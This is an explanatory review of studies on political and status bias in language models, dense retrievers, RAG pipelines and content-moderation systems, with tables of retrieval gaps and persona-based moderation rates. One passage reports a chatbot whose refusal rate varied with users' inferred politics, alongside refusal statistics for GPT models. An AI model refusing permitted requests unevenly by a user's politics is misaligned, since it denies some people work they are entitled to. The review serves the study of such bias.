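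In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight language models to guess the social status of people with various Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for upper-class surnames than for common ones. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname. Five models, including Gemini, scored the two groups almost identically, and none of the other three clearly favoured the upper-class surnames.

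Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The applicants' files also contained plenty of relevant evidence, and a model given less evidence might rely more on the name.

### Search results and the politics of the query

A dense retriever turns a query and every document in a collection into vectors, then ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. Dense retrievers run searches for people and also find documents for language models to use in their answers.

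Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested whether retrieval results depend on the query's political lean. They used five dense retrievers, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which Rozado examined in his report on Wikipedia. For comparison, they added BM25, an older formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

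The collection held about 17,000 news articles that AllSides had grouped by story. To balance the collection, the researchers kept only groups with as many left-leaning as right-leaning articles. They then sampled 1,000 stories and had GPT-5 mini list the angles in a centrist article on each, such as economics or fairness. For each angle, the model wrote one query that a left-leaning reader might type and one that a right-leaning reader might, which gave 3,723 matched pairs. In one pair about the minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about how an increase would help low-paid workers, and the right-leaning query is about what it would cost small businesses.

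The political lean of a set of search results is

lean = (number of right-leaning articles − number of left-leaning articles) / k

where k is the number of results, usually ten. The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the left-leaning query returns five left-leaning articles, three right-leaning ones and two from the centre. Its lean is (3 − 5) / 10, or −0.2. If the right-leaning query returns four from each side and two from the centre, its lean is 0. The gap between the two queries is 0.2, which corresponds to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one.

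The table gives the average gap for each retriever. A positive number means that queries tended to return articles from their own political side.

| Retriever | Matched pairs | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.136 |
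| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.195 |

Every retriever favoured the query's own side. All the gaps are statistically significant, though Qwen3's gap on Reddit is only barely so. For the matched pairs, the effect is small, amounting to one replaced article in every four to nine pairs of searches.

The Reddit questions come from two forums, one for questions to liberals and one for questions to conservatives. Two language models classified each author's politics from the body of the post. The researchers kept the questions whose authors both models classified the same way, 1,327 from liberals and 1,225 from conservatives, and used only the post titles as queries.

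The Reddit gaps look much larger partly because the researchers calculated them differently. Most of the articles the retrievers returned did not help answer the question, so the score counts only those that two language models both judged relevant. If only two of the ten articles count, replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 1 instead of 0.2. Across all ten articles, the dense retrievers' gaps were about 0.02 to 0.06, and BM25 had almost none.

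### Vocabulary and the query vectors

A retriever could favour the asker's side just by matching words, without representing anything about politics. To check this, Tang and colleagues scored every word by how much more often it occurs in right-leaning queries than in left-leaning ones, and added up the scores in each query. They then fitted a straight line to the matched pairs:

gap = α + β × (right-leaning query's vocabulary score − left-leaning query's vocabulary score)

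Here α is the predicted gap when both queries in a pair have the same vocabulary score. It ranged from 0.018 to 0.038 and was significantly above zero for all six retrievers. The researchers conclude that the dense retrievers respond to more than surface vocabulary.

The result for BM25 weakens that conclusion. BM25 matches only words, so its whole gap must come from vocabulary, but the adjustment reduced the gap only from 0.043 to 0.038. The adjustment must therefore miss most of the effect of vocabulary. It uses a single total per query, which doesn't show which words the query shares with which articles. For example, a query containing "job losses" will find articles about job losses whatever its total score.

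On the Reddit questions, where the researchers used all ten results, the same adjustment left no significant gap for BGE and Qwen3, but the other three dense retrievers still had one.

Tang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell left-leaning queries from right-leaning ones by their vectors alone. In the four dense retrievers whose inner workings are open, the probes reached about 85% on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In all of these models except BGE, the vectors at most layers held more political information than the initial word vectors, which ignore context. This is better evidence than the vocabulary adjustment is that the models represent something political beyond single words, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove the ranking depends on it.

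Topic influences the vectors much more than politics does. The average cosine similarity between the two queries in a pair was between 0.72 and 0.85, depending on the retriever, compared with between 0.20 and 0.63 for queries about different stories. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *PRISM* that general embedding models give high similarity to articles about the same event even when the articles' politics differ.

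### Matching the asker and disfavouring one side

A tendency to match the asker's politics is different from an association between conservatives and negative words. If that association pushed right-leaning articles down the ranking, results would shift to the left for everyone. In the example with ten results, the average lean across the two queries is −0.1, which would reflect a shift common to both sides, while the gap of 0.2 between them measures matching. Tang and colleagues attribute the common shift in their own data to the collection and test only the gap.

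A search engine should also do some matching. Someone who asks what a higher minimum wage would cost small businesses wants articles about those costs, and right-leaning outlets may publish more of them. The two queries in a pair differ both in what they ask and in who seems to be asking. To separate these differences, a researcher could keep the question the same and add only a remark about the user's politics, such as "I'm a conservative".

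A link between political terms and sentiment in word vectors would affect searches that contain positive or negative words. If a collection had equal numbers of corruption stories about liberals and conservatives, but a search for "corrupt politicians" returned mostly stories about conservatives, that link could be the cause.

No published study appears to have run such a test on current embedding models or repeated Rozado's 2020 design on them. The comparison with text-embedding-3-large in his report on Wikipedia comes closest. It is therefore largely unknown whether today's embedding models place positive words nearer to liberals, as the static embeddings did.

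### From retrieved documents to written answers

Retrieved documents can also influence a language model's answers. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 200 neutral test questions, such as how gun control affects public safety, each paired with a liberal and a conservative answer. The embedding model GTE-base retrieved one document per question, and a language model then chose between the two answers. The researchers scored documents and answers on a scale from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative).

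The retrieved documents scored −0.43. If every document leaned one way or the other, that would mean about 71 liberal documents for every 29 conservative ones. The score also reflects any slant in the collection, so it does not show that the retriever itself favours liberal documents.

Without a retrieved document, four of the six language models (three versions of Llama and one of Mistral) gave mostly liberal answers, with scores from −0.81 to −0.89. With a document, they scored between −0.47 and −0.52. Retrieval brought their answers closer to the centre because the documents leaned left, but less than the models did.

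Kim and colleagues then trained versions of the retriever that favoured conservative documents to different degrees. As the documents became more conservative, so did the answers, and the relationship was linear. The largest Llama model gave balanced answers when the documents scored 0.04, and the smallest did so when they scored 0.40. If the original retriever's results lie on the same lines, a shift of 0.1 in the documents moves the answers by about 0.1 in the largest model and 0.06 in the smallest.

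At that rate, the gaps that Tang and colleagues found for matched pairs would change at most two or three answers in a hundred. This estimate is rough because Tang's team measured the lean of ten articles, while Kim and colleagues retrieved one document, and because the language models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Insults aimed at liberals and conservatives

Companies use moderation systems to flag hateful or threatening text. For the Manhattan Institute report *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) tested the system OpenAI was using in January 2023. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences, then inserted the names of different groups into each one. The system scored how likely each sentence was to be hateful.

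On average, sentences about liberals scored higher than the same sentences about conservatives, and those about Democrats scored higher than those about Republicans, so the system treated insults to the right more leniently. The pattern also held for "leftists" and "rightists" and for the other pairs of political labels tested. Other templates and adjective lists gave similar results.

The differences were modest. The choice among eight ideological labels explained 6.6% of the variation in scores, and among four party labels, 2.4%. Wording also mattered, since "right-wing people" scored higher than "leftists". In Rozado's ranking of 78 groups, all political labels were in the lower half, well below most racial and religious groups.

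Rozado found that the moderation system rated an insult to liberals as worse than the same insult to conservatives. The embeddings would suggest the opposite. Because *conservatives* lies nearer to negative words, a classifier that simply added up the pleasantness of the words in a sentence would rate the insult to conservatives as slightly worse. A moderation system learns which statements break a company's rules, so its scores may depend more on which groups its trainers wanted to protect than on how pleasant the words are. That explanation is incomplete because, as Rozado points out, the system usually gave more protection to groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, and liberals and Democrats are not generally among them.

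Nobody appears to have published a direct retest, and the 2023 figures may no longer apply. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that moderation changes over time without documentation. On the same kind of material, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. GPT-4.1 was most likely to refuse content about political figures, and GPT-5 content about abortion. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and found that some flagged hate speech that others accepted, with especially large inconsistencies between demographic groups, so a result for one company's system is weak evidence about another's.

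Political instructions can also change the judgements of a single model. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers told three language models to adopt left-wing or right-wing personas and judge content aimed at political groups. The table shows the percentage that each model classified as hateful.

| Model | Against liberals, left persona | Against liberals, right persona | Against conservatives, left persona | Against conservatives, right persona |
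|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 48 | 56 | 42 |
| Second model | 54 | 37 | 43 | 51 |
| Third model | 70 | 51 | 54 | 62 |

Llama was stricter when given a left-wing persona, whichever side the content attacked. The other two models were stricter about attacks on the persona's own side. In all three, the difference between personas was larger when the content attacked liberals. The personas were part of the instructions, so the experiment shows how easily someone could bias a moderation system, but not how these models behave by default.

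### Three possible harms

Political associations in language technology could lead to unequal treatment of users, distorted research results and less exposure to opposing views. The evidence is strongest for distorted research results.

Rozado's moderation test concerns unequal protection of the people a text insults. It has no bearing on complaints that platforms censor conservatives, which concern the people who write the posts. A Tech Policy Press review of research on those complaints found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives too heavily, but part of the review relies on work from 2021, so it is weak evidence about current systems. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) reports that automated classifiers agreed about equally with Republicans, Democrats and independents on what is offensive, but slightly more with Republicans on what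 is not.

Chatbots may treat users differently according to their apparent politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested an older version of ChatGPT with left-leaning and right-leaning requests on subjects such as abortion and gun laws. The chatbot's refusal rate depended partly on the political views it seemed to infer from what users said about themselves.

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment in search concerns dialect. Tang and colleagues also tested their retrievers on health questions written in African American Language, and every retriever ranked the right answer lower than it did for questions in mainstream English. A user who gets a worse answer to a medical question is clearly worse off. It is harder to say the same of a user who gets slightly more articles from one political side, because political searches have no single right answer.

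A tool's errors distort research results when they depend on what the researcher is studying, and a larger sample doesn't remove the distortion. Plisiecki and colleagues tested a Polish sentiment model and found that politicians' names alone shifted its ratings of neutral sentences, with a standard deviation of 4.35 points on a 100-point scale.

Suppose a researcher uses a sentiment tool to compare 10,000 tweets about the government with 10,000 about the opposition, and the scores of individual tweets have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then 10 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.14. If names alone create a difference of 2 points, it will be about 14 standard errors from zero, and the researcher will report a highly significant difference in tone that the tool itself produced.

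The evidence that search narrows people's exposure to opposing views is weaker. Tang and colleagues warn that results matching the user's politics may contribute to polarisation, but they did not study users. In their matched searches, both sides would see nearly the same mix of articles. People's choice of outlets may matter far more than one replaced article in several searches. A small effect could still add up for someone who searches for political news every day, but nobody has measured whether it does.

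People could also choose an assistant that agrees with them. Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to fine-tune an OpenAI model on several hundred right-leaning answers, and it then consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questionnaires. He worries that such systems will attract people who want their views confirmed, but he did not test whether people would prefer them.

Search engines could use political information to show readers a wider range of views. Sun and colleagues represented articles as vectors in which each entry stands for a contested topic, such as funding for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The entry is positive if the article takes a right-leaning position on the topic and negative if it takes a left-leaning one. A search engine could use an ordinary embedding model to find articles on the relevant subject, then use these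 vectors to pick some that take opposing positions.
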